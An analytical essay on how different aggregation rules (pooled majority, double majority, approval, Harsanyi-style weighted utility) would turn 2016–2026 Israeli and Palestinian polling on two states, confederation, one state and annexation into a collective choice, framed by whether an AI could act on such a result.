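# Aggregating Israeli and Palestinian preferences over a settlement, and whether an AI could act on the result

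## The populations, the proposed settlements and what it means to aggregate preferences

The Israeli–Palestinian conflict is a dispute over the land between the Jordan River and the Mediterranean Sea. Israel was established on most of that land in 1948. In the war of June 1967, it captured the rest, the West Bank (including East Jerusalem) and the Gaza Strip. Negotiators have met on and off since the 1991 Madrid conference, usually aiming for an independent Palestinian state beside Israel, but have never signed a final agreement.

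Since at least 2010, Israeli and Palestinian pollsters have worked together to ask both publics which settlements they would support. They report the results as percentages for each group. Choosing one settlement for everyone from these results requires an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one collective choice or ranking. Social choice theory, a field of economics and philosophy, studies such rules, and one of its basic findings is that reasonable rules can produce different choices from the same preferences.

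### The people of the territory

The Israeli population figures below come from Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics, as Ynet (2026) reported them. The others come from the Palestinian Central Bureau of Statistics (PCBS), which published them in *The status of the Palestinian people at the end of 2025* (2025).

| Group | Israeli bureau, September 2026 | Palestinian bureau, end of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
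| Jews and "others", settlers included | 7.83 million | outside its count |
| Arabs in Israel | 2.17 million, with East Jerusalem | 1.86 million, without East Jerusalem |
| Palestinians in the West Bank | outside its count | 3.43 million, with East Jerusalem |
| Palestinians in Gaza | outside its count | 2.13 million |

The Israeli total of 10.3 million also takes in 304,000 foreign nationals, who belong to neither people.

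Settlers are Israelis who live on land Israel captured in 1967. *Two States or One?* (Djerejian, Muasher and colleagues, 2018), a joint report by two American policy institutes, puts their number in the West Bank and East Jerusalem above 650,000. The number is almost certainly higher now.

Both bureaus count the Palestinians of East Jerusalem, so adding their figures counts these people twice. The Arab column in *Israeli Demographics* (2022), from INSS, a Tel Aviv research institute, includes them, and so does the Palestinian bureau's West Bank total, as IMEMC (2026), a Palestinian news site, explains. The gap between 2.17 and 1.86 million suggests that they number roughly 310,000, but the counts are nine months apart and the bureaus may not classify the same people as Arab or Palestinian.

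With the overlap removed, the territory has about 7.8 million Jews and "others" and 7.4 million Palestinians. The Palestinian figure matches the total in PCBS's *Press Release on the 78th Annual Commemoration of the Palestinian Nakba* (2026), which also reports 8.1 million Palestinians in the diaspora. The "others" are mostly immigrants from the former Soviet Union who have Jewish ancestry but no Jewish mother, along with non-Arab Christians. INSS counted 465,000 of them, using figures from about 2020. If they are excluded from the Jewish total, Palestinians slightly outnumber Jews.

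Polls and elections include only adults, which changes the balance between Jews and Palestinians. In PCBS's *Conditions of the Palestinian Population* (2026), 43 percent of people in the West Bank and Gaza are under 18, which leaves about 3.2 million adults. The Israeli figures that Ynet reported do not break down either group by age. If, for illustration, a third of Israel's Jews and a third of its Palestinian citizens were minors, there would be about 5.2 million adults on the Jewish side and 4.4 million on the Palestinian side, and a split of 51 to 49 among residents would become 54 to 46 among adults. Any share of minors in Israel below 43 percent would shift the balance in the same direction.

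Gaza's population is the hardest to count. PCBS estimates that it fell by 254,000, or 10.6 percent, in two years of war, through killing, displacement and worsening living conditions. The same release gives a pre-war population of about 2.2 million, but subtracting 254,000 from that leaves fewer than 2 million people, not the estimated 2.13 million. A 10.6 percent fall implies a starting population near 2.4 million, so PCBS presumably measured the decline against a different estimate. It also reports that about 100,000 people have left Gaza since October 2023, and a count of residents excludes them whether or not they intend to return.

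These groups live under very different political arrangements. Israeli Jews, including settlers, and Palestinian citizens of Israel can vote for the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Most Palestinians in East Jerusalem cannot, because they are residents of Israel but not citizens. Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza cannot vote for it either, although Israel had full control of around 60 percent of the West Bank when Djerejian and colleagues wrote. The Palestinian Authority, created under the Oslo accords of the 1990s, handles civil affairs in the other 40 percent.

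### The settlements on offer

The two-state solution means an independent Palestinian state beside Israel, and its outline has changed little in decades. In the version Djerejian and colleagues set out in their report, the border follows the lines of 4 June 1967, with equal-sized land swaps that let Israel keep some settlements. Samih al-Abid, who wrote the report's pages on borders, estimated that about 80 percent of settlers could stay where they were. Each state would have its capital in Jerusalem, the Palestinian state would have no military, and the parties would negotiate an answer to the refugee question.

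Pollsters also test a more detailed version, the peace package, which respondents have to judge as a whole. *Palestinian-Israeli Pulse* (2024), a joint poll by the Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research in Ramallah and a programme at Tel Aviv University, gives the text. Under the package, 100,000 Palestinian refugees would join family members in Israel. Israel would get the Jewish Quarter of Jerusalem's Old City and the Western Wall, and Palestine would get the Muslim and Christian quarters and the Temple Mount, which Muslims know as al-Haram al-Sharif. The September 2026 edition has eleven items, according to Wattan News Agency's *استطلاع للرأي* (2026), including an international monitoring force and American, Egyptian and Saudi guarantees. Djerejian and colleagues would instead place the whole Old City under a special regime. So two people who both favour "two states" may disagree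 about who should control the Old City.

A confederation keeps the two states but gives them open movement and some shared institutions, and it is much less worked out than the peace package. *Two States or One?* includes a case for two states, which dismisses the debates over all the alternatives as too "embryonic" to guide diplomacy. Its case for considering a single state replies that a one-state reality was already emerging, whether or not anyone had drafted terms for it. Both points matter when reading a poll, because people who support confederation are at present supporting an idea, while the peace package is a list of concessions.

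An equal single state covers the whole territory and gives Jews and Palestinians the same rights. In an unequal single state, one people lacks equal rights, and the pollsters asked about two versions of it. They asked Israeli Jews about "annexation of the West Bank without equal rights for Palestinians". They asked Palestinians, and Palestinian citizens of Israel, about a state of Palestine in which Jews lack full rights. These are opposite outcomes, so their supporters cannot be added together. They also cover different land, since annexing the West Bank leaves out Gaza. The 2026 poll asked Israelis about annexing Gaza in a separate question.

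Annexation is a legal act by which Israel would declare sovereignty over the West Bank. The resulting settlement would depend on the rights Palestinians there received. Full equality would bring it close to an equal single state without Gaza, while the joint pollsters describe annexation without equality as, in practice, one unequal and undemocratic state. Tel Aviv University's *Peace Index* (2026), a survey of Israelis only, uses a different wording, annexation "with limited rights". It also includes continuation of the status quo, which is missing from the joint poll's list of settlements.

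### The status quo in late 2026

The status quo is changing. In October 2025 an American-brokered ceasefire halted the war in Gaza that began after Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled the territory, attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. A month later the UN Security Council endorsed President Trump's twenty-point plan in *Resolution 2803 (2025)*. The plan puts Gaza under a transitional Board of Peace chaired by Trump, while a committee of Palestinian technocrats runs daily services. An international stabilization force is to oversee disarmament as Israeli troops withdraw. The plan bars Israel from annexing Gaza. Its commitment to Palestinian statehood is weak, since it offers only that conditions "may finally be in place for a credible pathway" once Gaza has recovered and the Palestinian Authority has reformed. The Board's mandate runs to the end of 2027.

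Very little of this had happened by early December 2026. Naharnet's *Trump meets 'Board of Peace' on Gaza plan* (2026) reported that Israel had just agreed to admit a first pilot of the force, with troops from Morocco and Uganda, but that the technocrats were still waiting to enter. Hamas had agreed to hand over its weapons in stages as Israel withdrew. Israel had not accepted that agreement, according to Arab News' *Who will really govern Gaza as Israel clears limited multinational force?*. The zone behind the ceasefire line had grown from 53 to about 64 percent of Gaza, by PCBS's figures.

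Israel also lacked a new government. The election of 27 October left both Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and his challenger, the former army chief Gadi Eisenkot, short of a majority, and Eisenkot got the first chance to form a coalition (Scheer, 2026, *Netanyahu rival Eisenkot seeks 'wide' government but path to power uncertain*). Gândul's *Negocieri intense în Israel* lists 53 seats for Netanyahu's bloc, 48 for Eisenkot's and 19 for Arab parties; a majority takes 61. On 5 December Eisenkot was still negotiating. His fallback was a minority government that would take office with the Arab parties' votes and abstentions.

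### The five parts of an aggregation rule

Three neighbours, Ann, Bob and Cem, share a yard and have to decide whether to turn it into parking, a lawn or a vegetable garden. Here is how much each neighbour wants each option, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Parking | Lawn | Vegetable garden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Bob | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Cem | 0 | 4 | 10 |

The winning option can depend on how the neighbours report their preferences, even if the preferences themselves stay the same. If they rank the options, parking wins because it is the first choice of two of the three neighbours and beats each rival two to one in a head-to-head vote. If they mark every option they could accept, and everyone accepts anything they score at 4 or above, the lawn wins with three approvals to parking's two. If they score the options by strength of preference and the scores are added up, the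 vegetable garden wins with 16 points, against 12 for the lawn and 10 for parking. Adding the scores assumes that a 5 from Ann stands for the same strength of feeling as a 5 from Cem, and that Cem has not inflated his 10.

The electorate is the set of people whose preferences the rule counts. If Bob is only a tenant and the other two refuse him a vote, their first choices split one to one and parking no longer has a majority.

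The list of options matters just as much. If nobody thinks of proposing a lawn, approval voting selects parking.

The threshold is the level of support an option needs. Parking and the lawn both meet a simple majority threshold, so the neighbours need another way to choose between them. Only the lawn meets a unanimity threshold. A double majority, which requires an option to win within each family, also leaves only the lawn if Ann and Bob belong to one family and Cem to another.

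The default, which is what happens if no option passes, also matters. Suppose the neighbours vote on first choices and insist on unanimity. Nothing passes, and the yard stays as it is. If it is bare mud, all three have a reason to compromise. If Cem already grows vegetables there, he has what he wants and can keep refusing to compromise.

All five parts are open in the Israeli–Palestinian case. The electorate could be the adults now living between the river and the sea, or it could include refugees and others abroad. The list of options could leave out settlements that deny one people equal rights, or keep them in because many respondents support them. The joint polls determine the form of the answer only incidentally, by having respondents judge each settlement separately. The published percentages therefore work like approvals, and they do not show which of two settlements a person would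 choose after supporting both. In 2024, 44 percent of Palestinians and 34 percent of Israeli Jews backed neither two states nor either of the single-state alternatives. The threshold could be a majority of everyone together (a pooled count) or a majority within each people (a double majority). The default is usually the current situation, which harms a family in Gaza far more than a family in Tel Aviv.

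An AI system instructed to serve "what people want" in this territory would need a setting for each of the five. The instruction doesn't specify any of them, and Israelis and Palestinians dispute them all. The question is whether any combination of settings is defensible enough for an AI to act on.

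## What joint polls have found, and how far the answer depends on the question

Most of the figures that an aggregation rule could use here come from the *Palestinian-Israeli Pulse*, a series of joint polls. Other pollsters word their questions about the same settlements differently and can get very different results. In 2026, their figures for Palestinian support for a state beside Israel ranged from 27 to 66 percent.

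### How the Pulse works

Khalil Shikaki, who directs the Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research (PSR) in Ramallah, runs the Pulse with Nimrod Rosler and Alon Yakter of Tel Aviv University and the pollster Dahlia Scheindlin. The four write the questions together, more than 80 for each survey, and poll both peoples in the same month. The series began in June 2016, but Scheindlin writes in JFJFP's *War, apartheid, dehumanization* that Shikaki's joint studies go back to 2000.

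In July 2024, PSR and Tel Aviv University interviewed 1,270 Palestinian adults face to face, 830 in the West Bank and East Jerusalem and 440 in Gaza. In Israel, 900 adults answered through survey panels: 500 Jews, another 200 Jews from West Bank settlements, and 200 Palestinian citizens of Israel. Settlers and Palestinian citizens made up a larger share of this sample than of the Israeli population, so there were enough of them to report on separately. The pollsters then weighted each group to its actual share of the population.

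The published margins of error are 3.5 points for the Palestinian sample and 3.34 for the Israeli one. The standard formula gives wider margins for smaller groups, about 5 points for the 440 Gazans and 7 for the 200 Palestinian citizens of Israel. The formula assumes a random sample, and an online panel isn't one, because its members signed up to answer surveys.

Gaza was the hardest place to poll because the war had driven most people from their homes. The pollsters drew 15 of their 44 Gaza locations from ordinary residential areas, 12 from shelters in buildings and 17 from tent camps. They also set quotas for people from every governorate. For a poll published a month earlier, PSR (2024) had almost doubled its Gaza sample because the size and distribution of the population were uncertain.

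That uncertainty also affects how much weight Gazans should get in the Palestinian total, but the total changes little as a result. In the September 2026 round, 59 percent of Gazans and 36 percent of West Bankers supported a confederation. The Palestinian total was 45 percent, so Gazans must have made up about 39 percent of the weighted sample. If their true share were five points lower, the total would drop by about one point.

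### Support for two states since 2016

The table shows the percentage of each group that supports the two-state solution. The figures up to 2024 come from PSR and Tel Aviv University, and those for 2026 from Wattan News Agency's account of the latest round.

| | June 2016 | June 2018 | Sept. 2020 | Dec. 2022 | July 2024 | Sept. 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Palestinians | 51 | 43 | 43 | 33 | 40 | 49 |
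| Israeli Jews | 53 | 43 | 42 | 34 | 21 | 24 |
| Settlers only | 24 | 33 | 13 | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| Palestinian citizens of Israel | 87 | 82 | 59 | 60 | 72 | 84 |

June 2016 was the last time majorities of both Palestinians and Israeli Jews supported two states. Jewish support fell 19 points by December 2022, ten months before the Hamas attack, and another 13 by July 2024. The three-point rise since then is too small to mean much. Palestinian support reached its low in 2022, before the war, and has since risen 16 points, almost back to its June 2016 level.

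The Palestinian rise coincided with a fall in the share of Palestinians who saw a military way out of the conflict, from 61 to 47 percent between the last two rounds. PSR (2026), polling on its own in August, also found that more Palestinians doubted what armed struggle had achieved and more supported negotiations, but it called the shift fragile.

Support for two states among Israeli Jews varies widely by age, religion and politics. In 2024, 8 percent of the youngest adults (up to their mid-thirties) supported two states, compared with 38 percent of those aged 55 and over. The pollsters link this gap partly to young Jews being more religiously observant and partly to their having grown up without any peace negotiations. Among Jews with an opinion in Tel Aviv University's July 2026 Peace Index, 8 percent of those who vote for the governing coalition supported two states, compared with 51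 percent of opposition voters.

The Pulse's figure for all Israelis was 35 percent in 2026, which is 11 points higher than the figure for Jewish Israelis because it includes Palestinian citizens. The two are easy to confuse, and one of Wattan's own headlines gives the Jewish figure, 24 percent, as the figure for "Israelis".

### The other settlements in 2026

These are the percentages of each group that supported each settlement in September 2026. A dash means that the pollsters did not ask that group the question or that Wattan gives no figure.

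| | Palestinians | Israeli Jews | Palestinian citizens of Israel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-state solution | 49 | 24 | 84 |
| Confederation | 45 | 15 | 64 |
| Peace package | 44 | 23 | – |
| Equal single state | 38 | 13 | – |
| Unequal single state, Palestinian-ruled | 41 | – | – |
| Unequal single state, Israeli-ruled (annexation of the West Bank) | – | 42 | – |

None of these settlements has majority support among Palestinians or among Israeli Jews. The most popular one among Israeli Jews is annexation without equal rights. Wattan reports its support as 41 percent in a headline and 42 percent in the article. The 42 percent figure is almost certainly right, because the article also puts annexation 18 points ahead of a two-state solution.

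Palestinian support for every option listed rose between 2024 and 2026. It rose by 9 points for two states, 10 for confederation and for the peace package, 13 for a single state with equal rights, and 8 for a single state in which Jews lack equal rights. Because support for the alternatives also rose, the increase for two states does not by itself show that Palestinians were coming round to partition.

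Both can be true because one person can support several settlements. Palestinian support for two states, an equal single state and an unequal single state adds up to 128 percent, so at least 14 percent of Palestinians must have supported more than one. The real share is probably much larger, judging by 2024, when the pollsters measured the overlap. After they set aside everyone who supported two states or an equal single state, support for the unequal single state dropped from 33 to 8 percent among Palestinians, but only from 42 to 36 percent among Israeli Jews.

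In 2024, about three quarters of the Palestinians who supported an unequal single state also supported a democratic alternative, while most Israeli Jews who supported annexation without equal rights supported neither alternative. Support for an unequal state therefore looks firmer among Israeli Jews than among Palestinians. But the method favours the two-state solution, because it counts anyone who supports both two states and an unequal single state as a two-state supporter, even if they prefer the unequal state.

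### The peace package and its parts

The peace package gets about as much support as the general idea of two states. In June 2018, 42 percent of Palestinians, 45 percent of Israeli Jews and 53 percent of all Israelis supported the package. By 2026, Jewish support had almost halved. Palestinian support had risen to 44 percent, the highest the Pulse has recorded, mainly because support in Gaza reached 55 percent.

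Support for the individual terms is much lower. The pollsters ask about each of the eleven terms before asking about the whole. These were the percentages in favour in July 2024.

| Item | Palestinians | Israeli Jews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mutual recognition and an end to all claims | 36 | 41 |
| A Palestinian state without heavy weapons | 11 | 44 |
| Democracy in both states | 40 | 60 |
| A multinational force in Palestine | 31 | 43 |
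| Full Palestinian sovereignty, with two Israeli early-warning stations for 15 years | 28 | 24 |
| The 1967 borders with equal land swaps | 34 | 21 |
| A capital for each state in Jerusalem | 24 | 14 |
| Division of the Old City | 22 | 13 |
| Return of about 100,000 refugees to Israel, compensation for others | 57 | 8 |
| American, Egyptian and Saudi guarantees | 45 | 35 |
| A wider peace with all Arab states | 46 | 44 |
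| **The whole package** | **34** | **25** |

None of the eleven items won a majority of both Palestinians and Israeli Jews, so all of them would have failed in item-by-item votes where either people could block. Yet a third of Palestinians and a quarter of Israeli Jews accepted the items as a package. At least 23 percent of Palestinians must have supported the package without supporting a state that lacks heavy weapons, and at least 17 percent of Israeli Jews must have supported it without supporting the refugee clause. These people were willing to trade, and deciding each issue separately would not take that into account.

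The two publics also heard slightly different texts. In the item on mutual recognition, the pollsters told Israeli Jews that the Palestinian state would fight terror against Israelis, and told Palestinians that Israel would fight terror against Palestinians. On Jerusalem, each side heard about its own capital first. This is reasonable for testing how each public would respond to its own leaders' presentation of a deal, but it probably makes the package look a little more acceptable than a single neutral text would.

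### What the incentives changed

In 2024 the pollsters also tested whether extra terms could increase support for the peace package. Half of each sample heard one-sided incentives, which promised something to the respondent's own side and asked for nothing in return. The other half heard paired incentives, in which each side gave something and got something. Respondents then said whether the new term made them more or less likely to support the package. Before hearing any incentive, 34 percent of Palestinians and 25 percent of Israeli Jews supported it.

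| What Palestinians get / what Israelis get | Palestinians, own gain only | Palestinians, both terms | Israeli Jews, own gain only | Israeli Jews, both terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Israeli army leaves / security cooperation continues | 54 | 36 | 57 | 39 |
| Israel fights incitement / Palestine fights incitement | 44 | 34 | 60 | 61 |
| Palestinians can work in Israel / Israeli factories can stay in Palestine | 65 | 54 | 52 | 41 |
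| Israel acknowledges Palestinians' historic ties to the land / Palestine recognizes Israel as the state of the Jewish people | 49 | 29 | 59 | 34 |
| Compensation, homes and land for refugees / compensation for Jews who left Arab countries | 54 | 41 | 56 | 31 |
| Israel frees all Palestinian prisoners / Palestine merges all armed factions into one force | 66 | 42 | 51 | 16 |

When pollsters offered incentives from one side only, they found four majorities among Palestinians and six among Israeli Jews. No single version of the peace package won a majority on both sides, so PSR and Tel Aviv University's summary is only loosely right to report majorities on both sides for a package. Support was 66 percent among Palestinians told that Israel would free all prisoners, and 51 percent among Israeli Jews told that Palestine would disarm its factions. When the pollsters combined the two promises,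 support fell to 42 percent among Palestinians and 16 percent among Israeli Jews.

The paired incentives come closer to a real negotiation, but none of the six pairs won majorities of both Palestinians and Israeli Jews. Fighting incitement, including in school textbooks, won over Israeli Jews but did not change Palestinian support. The exchange of jobs for factories came closest, with a Palestinian majority and 41 percent of Israeli Jews. The pollsters give no figures here for Palestinian citizens of Israel, but roughly nine in ten of them would have had to support this pair for it to win a majority of all Israelis. Without any incentive, 69 percent of them supported the package.

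Earlier and later rounds had similar results. Tel Aviv University (2020) reports that in 2020 three pairs made a majority of Israeli Jews more likely to support the package, but none did so among Palestinians. In 2026 the incitement pair raised Jewish support from 23 to 63 percent, and the jobs-for-factories pair raised Palestinian support to 52 percent. Wattan reports only one side's figure for each pair, so it is unclear whether any pair won majority support from both publics.

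Another reason to discount all these percentages is that they count opponents as full supporters if a new term made them even slightly "more likely" to support the package, though they may still vote against it. The pollsters start with the package's supporters, subtract those whom the new term made less likely to support it, and add the opponents whom it made more likely to. For example, 34 percent of Palestinians supported the package and 63 percent opposed it. With the promise of jobs in Israel, about a tenth of the supporters became less likely to support it, which leaves 30 points, and 54 percent of the opponents became more likely to, which adds 34. The total is 64, close to the published 65.

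In 2018 the pollsters ran a stricter test. Half the sample judged the original package, and the other half judged a version that already included three sweeteners (Tel Aviv University 2018). Among all Israelis, 46 percent supported the original and 53 percent supported the sweetened version. This seven-point gain is useful and comes from people judging a complete deal, but it is far smaller than most of the gains in the table.

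### Peace or war

On another question from July 2024, a majority on each side did choose the same answer. The pollsters asked respondents to choose between a regional war, involving Lebanon, Yemen and possibly Iran, and a regional peace that included a two-state agreement and normal relations between Israel and Arab states. Among Palestinians, 65 percent chose peace, as did 62 percent of Israelis (55 percent of Israeli Jews and 89 percent of Palestinian citizens of Israel).

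In the same survey, only 21 percent of Israeli Jews supported the two-state solution. At least a third of them therefore did not support two states but would accept them as part of a regional peace if the alternative was war. The difference arises partly because the regional peace question offered normal relations with Arab states, and partly because it removed the option of carrying on as before. The question is a good test of what people would accept if they believed war was coming, but it does not reliably show how they would vote while the status quo remained available. When Tel Aviv University's March 2026 Peace Index included the status quo as an option, 31 percent of Israeli Jews supported keeping it.

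### Other pollsters, other questions

The clearest evidence that wording matters comes from a PSR poll of September 2024, in which support varied by question although the sample and date were the same. The Analytical Research and Sources Archive, a website that collects poll extracts, reports that 39 percent of Palestinians supported "the concept of a two-state solution". When PSR asked about an "independent Palestinian state" instead, 59 percent were in favour. When it asked people to choose among several outcomes, 51 percent picked two states on the 1967 borders.

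Several organisations polled in 2026, and their questions differ at least as much. Rosenberg reported Gallup's results in *Support for two-state solution collapses* (2026). The American pollster Pew Research Center published its results in *Many Israelis and Palestinians Say They Cannot Coexist Peacefully* (2026). Yohanan covered two polls, a telephone survey of 400 West Bank Palestinians by INSS, the Tel Aviv institute, in *Poll: West Bank Palestinians split on whether Israel has right to exist* (2026), and PSR's October poll in *Poll: Support for Hamas continues to decline among Palestinians* (2026). i24NEWS reported a survey by the Jerusalem Media and Communication Centre (JMCC).

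| Pollster | What the question was about | Gaza included? | Palestinians | Israelis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew | Whether Israel and a Palestinian state can find a way to coexist peacefully | No | 21 | 17 |
| INSS | Choice of one outcome out of four | No | 27 | – |
| Gallup | Support for a Palestinian state beside Israel | No | 32 | 26 |
| JMCC | Preferred solution | Yes | 48 | – |
| Pulse | Support for the two-state solution | Yes | 49 | 35 |
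| PSR | Support for a state on the 1967 lines with East Jerusalem as its capital | Yes | 53 | – |

Leaving out Gaza does not seem to explain why the three polls that did so have the three lowest Palestinian figures. In PSR's October poll, support was higher in the West Bank (56 percent) than in Gaza (48 percent), so dropping Gaza would have raised the total. In the West Bank alone, PSR and Gallup differ by 24 points, which must come from the wording, the fieldwork or the timing. The wording probably accounts for some of the gap, because PSR's question names two things Palestinians want, the 1967 lines and a capital in East Jerusalem.

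Pew's figures are the lowest because it asked a different question. According to Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026), interviewers asked face to face whether a way can be found for the two states to live in peace. A person can want two states and still answer no. In the Pulse, 84 percent of Palestinian citizens of Israel support two states, but Pew found that only 23 percent of Arab Israelis thought peaceful coexistence possible, while 46 percent said they did not know or declined to answer, according to The Times of Israel's *Pew poll finds majority of Israelis and Palestinian say two-state coexistence impossible* (2026). Pew also conducted its interviews during and just after the Iran war, which is unlikely to have made people hopeful.

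Support for a settlement also varies with whether people think it is possible. In the 2024 Pulse, 68 percent of Israelis who thought two states still feasible supported them, against 11 percent of those who did not. The influence could run either way, since people may call a settlement impossible because they dislike it. But some of the low support probably reflects a belief that the plan would fail. In 2026 half of Israeli Jews expected a two-state agreement to increase violence. If they stopped expecting that, some of them might come to support the agreement without any change in what they want.

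The INSS result of 27 percent for two states comes from a forced choice. The other options were a Palestinian state over the whole territory with no permanent Jewish presence (26 percent), one binational state with full equality (22 percent), and a Palestinian state over the whole territory in which Jews could live (17 percent). A forced choice shows which option people prefer most, which the Pulse does not, but the result depends heavily on the options offered. In October 2025 the Arab Barometer, a regional survey, also asked Palestinians to choose, and The Jerusalem Post reported that 56 percent in the West Bank and 64 percent in Gaza picked two states. Only 6 percent picked a single state, 12 percent a confederation and 16 percent "another solution".

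Opinion may have changed in the eight months between the two surveys, and a telephone poll by an Israeli institute may reach different people, or get different answers, than door-to-door interviewers do. But the options offered also differed. The two-state option won by a wide margin on a list with one generic single state, where someone who wants all of the land has no obvious choice. It barely came first on a list with three kinds of single state, two of them Palestinian-ruled.

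INSS also asked whether the two peoples *could* live together in one state with equal civil rights. According to Arab 48's *استطلاع بالضفة* (2026), 46 percent said yes, more than twice as many as chose that outcome. Questions about acceptance also tend to get high figures. In Geneva Initiative's *Perceptions and Attitudes towards the Two State Solution* (2026), 66 percent said they would accept a negotiated Palestinian state based on the 1967 borders, although 84 percent thought it unlikely to happen soon. The Geneva Initiative campaigns for two states, but the result is plausible because people may accept a negotiated deal that isn't their first choice.

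### What a rule can take from these figures

A rule that counts approvals can use the Pulse percentages directly, whether it pools everyone or treats each people separately.

An aggregation rule that needs rankings can't use polls that only ask whether people support each option. In 2024, 40 percent of Palestinians supported two states, 25 percent supported an equal single state, and 17 percent supported both. If all those who support both prefer two states, that option leads by 40 to 8. If they all prefer the equal single state, it leads by 25 to 23. The published figures fit either case, but the pollsters could settle this by asking people who support both which they would choose.

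The polls also provide little information about intensity, meaning how much people care. Some Pulse questions separate strong from moderate support, but two people who care equally may choose different answers, and neither answer shows what a person would give up. The incentive experiments come closer, because they test whether an added incentive changes a person's answer about the deal.

Open-ended answers and focus groups can help explain why people reject a settlement. Pew collected 1,585 explanations in Arabic and Hebrew, in which Israelis often described a Palestinian state as a threat to Israel's existence and Palestinians often named the occupation as the main obstacle. Pew did not turn these into percentages because the people who gave them might not represent everyone. RAND, an American research institute, held 33 focus groups with Israelis and Palestinians in 2018 and 2019, well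 before the current war, and found deep distrust on both sides. Groups like these are too few and too small to show how many people reject a settlement.

Anyone who applies an aggregation rule to polling data therefore also has to choose which poll question to use. In 2026, that choice alone could put Palestinian support for a state beside Israel well below half or comfortably above it.

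## Counting every resident equally in one vote

The simplest rule is a pooled count, which gives one vote to every adult living between the Jordan River and the Mediterranean, whichever people they belong to. It is a way of choosing a settlement, and the majority could choose two states, annexation or an equal single state. People easily confuse the rule with the last option because many who want an equal single state also argue for equal votes.

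The case for pooling all residents' votes starts from equality. A woman in Gaza and a settler in the West Bank will both have to live with the result, and it is hard to explain to either of them why their vote should count for less. Pooling also avoids having to assign every resident to one of the two peoples, including nearly 2 million Palestinian citizens of Israel and the immigrants whom Israel's statistics bureau lists as "others". Finally, pooling gives neither people a veto. A veto protects the status quo, which leaves most Palestinians without a vote for the government whose army controls most of the West Bank and Gaza.

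### May's theorem

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that when there are two options, majority rule is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions. Horan, Osborne and Sanver (2019), in *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule*, state three:

- Anonymity: it makes no difference who cast which vote. If an Israeli and a Palestinian swap ballots, the result stays the same.
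- Neutrality: the rule favours neither option. Requiring 60 percent for any change breaks this condition, because it favours the status quo.
- Positive responsiveness: if the options are tied and one person switches sides, the option that gained the vote wins.

The proof can be illustrated with 100 voters choosing between two options. Anonymity means that only the totals matter. At 50 to 50, neutrality requires a tie, since any reason to pick one option would be an equally good reason to pick the other. If one voter then switches sides, the count becomes 51 to 49, and positive responsiveness requires the larger side to win. That side still wins if more voters switch to it.

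A double majority, which requires a majority among Israelis and a majority among Palestinians, fails the anonymity condition because swapping ballots between an Israeli and a Palestinian can change the result. Anyone who wants to count the peoples separately therefore has to reject anonymity and explain why membership of a people should matter. May's theorem does not rule out such a reason. It also applies only to a given list of voters, so it cannot be used to decide whether Israelis and Palestinians belong on the same list.

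The theorem covers only two options because many different rules meet its conditions when there are three or more. Horan and colleagues give a seven-voter example, which works as follows if the options are settlements.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Two states | Confederation | Equal single state |
| 2 | Confederation | Equal single state | Two states |
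| 1 | Confederation | Two states | Equal single state |
| 1 | Equal single state | Two states | Confederation |

In head-to-head votes, two states beats both confederation and the equal single state by 4 to 3. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, confederation wins with 9 points, against 8 for two states and 4 for the equal single state. Both methods treat all voters and all options alike. But the winner under the points method depends on an option that loses under both methods, because two states would win if the equal single state were removed from the list.

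Horan and colleagues show that if removing losing options must never change the result, a voting rule has to pick whichever option beats all the others head to head. There may be no such option, because a majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A. The *Pulse* polls did not collect rankings, so they cannot show whether Israeli and Palestinian preferences form such a cycle. Majority rule is therefore enough to decide a yes-or-no vote on one settlement, but not always a choice among six.

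### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi argued for adding up people's gains and losses instead. His aggregation theorem, published in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), assumes that each person's preferences over gambles are consistent enough to represent with numbers, called utilities. It also assumes that the overall judgement of what is best is consistent in the same way and respects unanimity, so that if everyone finds two prospects equally good, they are equally good overall. It follows that overall value is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Mongin (1994) writes it as u = Σaᵢuᵢ + b, where uᵢ is person i's utility, aᵢ is that person's weight and b is a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

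The formula includes only individual persons, not peoples. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, describe the unanimity premise as a form of ethical individualism, which leaves no room for what Harsanyi called "the separate interests of a superindividual state". A nation's independence still counts, but only as much as it matters to individual people.

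The weights are hard to set. Suppose Dana, an Israeli, most wants annexation and least wants an equal single state, and Samir, a Palestinian, wants the reverse. Each person's best outcome scores 1 and their worst scores 0. Dana finds a two-state settlement as good as a gamble with a 60 percent chance of annexation and a 40 percent chance of an equal single state, so two states scores 0.6 on her scale. Samir finds it as good as a gamble with a 50 percent chance of each, so two states scores 0.5 on his.

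| | Annexation | Two states | Equal single state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dana | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Samir | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sum with equal weights | 1 | **1.1** | 1 |
| Sum with Dana's weight doubled | **2** | 1.7 | 1 |
| Sum with Samir's weight doubled | 1 | 1.6 | **2** |

Any of the three settlements can win, and all three sums are consistent with the theorem. To choose among them, we have to know whether the difference between the worst and best settlements is as large for Dana as it is for Samir. Annexation might leave Samir under military rule for life, while Dana might fear for her family's safety in a single state.

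Polls do not measure this. They rarely ask about gambles, and even answers about gambles would only fix each person's own scale. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, accepts that utilities must be in the same units to be added, and he expects significant errors when we judge people from a very different culture. He still thinks such comparisons are meaningful, and fairly manageable for the ordinary pleasures and calamities of life. He is much less confident about cultural enjoyments that an outsider cannot share. By that standard, it should be feasible to compare two families who have lost their homes, but it may not be feasible to compare what the Temple Mount means to a religious Jew and to a Muslim.

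The argument has a further gap, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk trace to the economist Amartya Sen. Even if well-being is measured on a common scale, the theorem allows giving extra weight to the worst off, who in this territory would mostly be people in Gaza.

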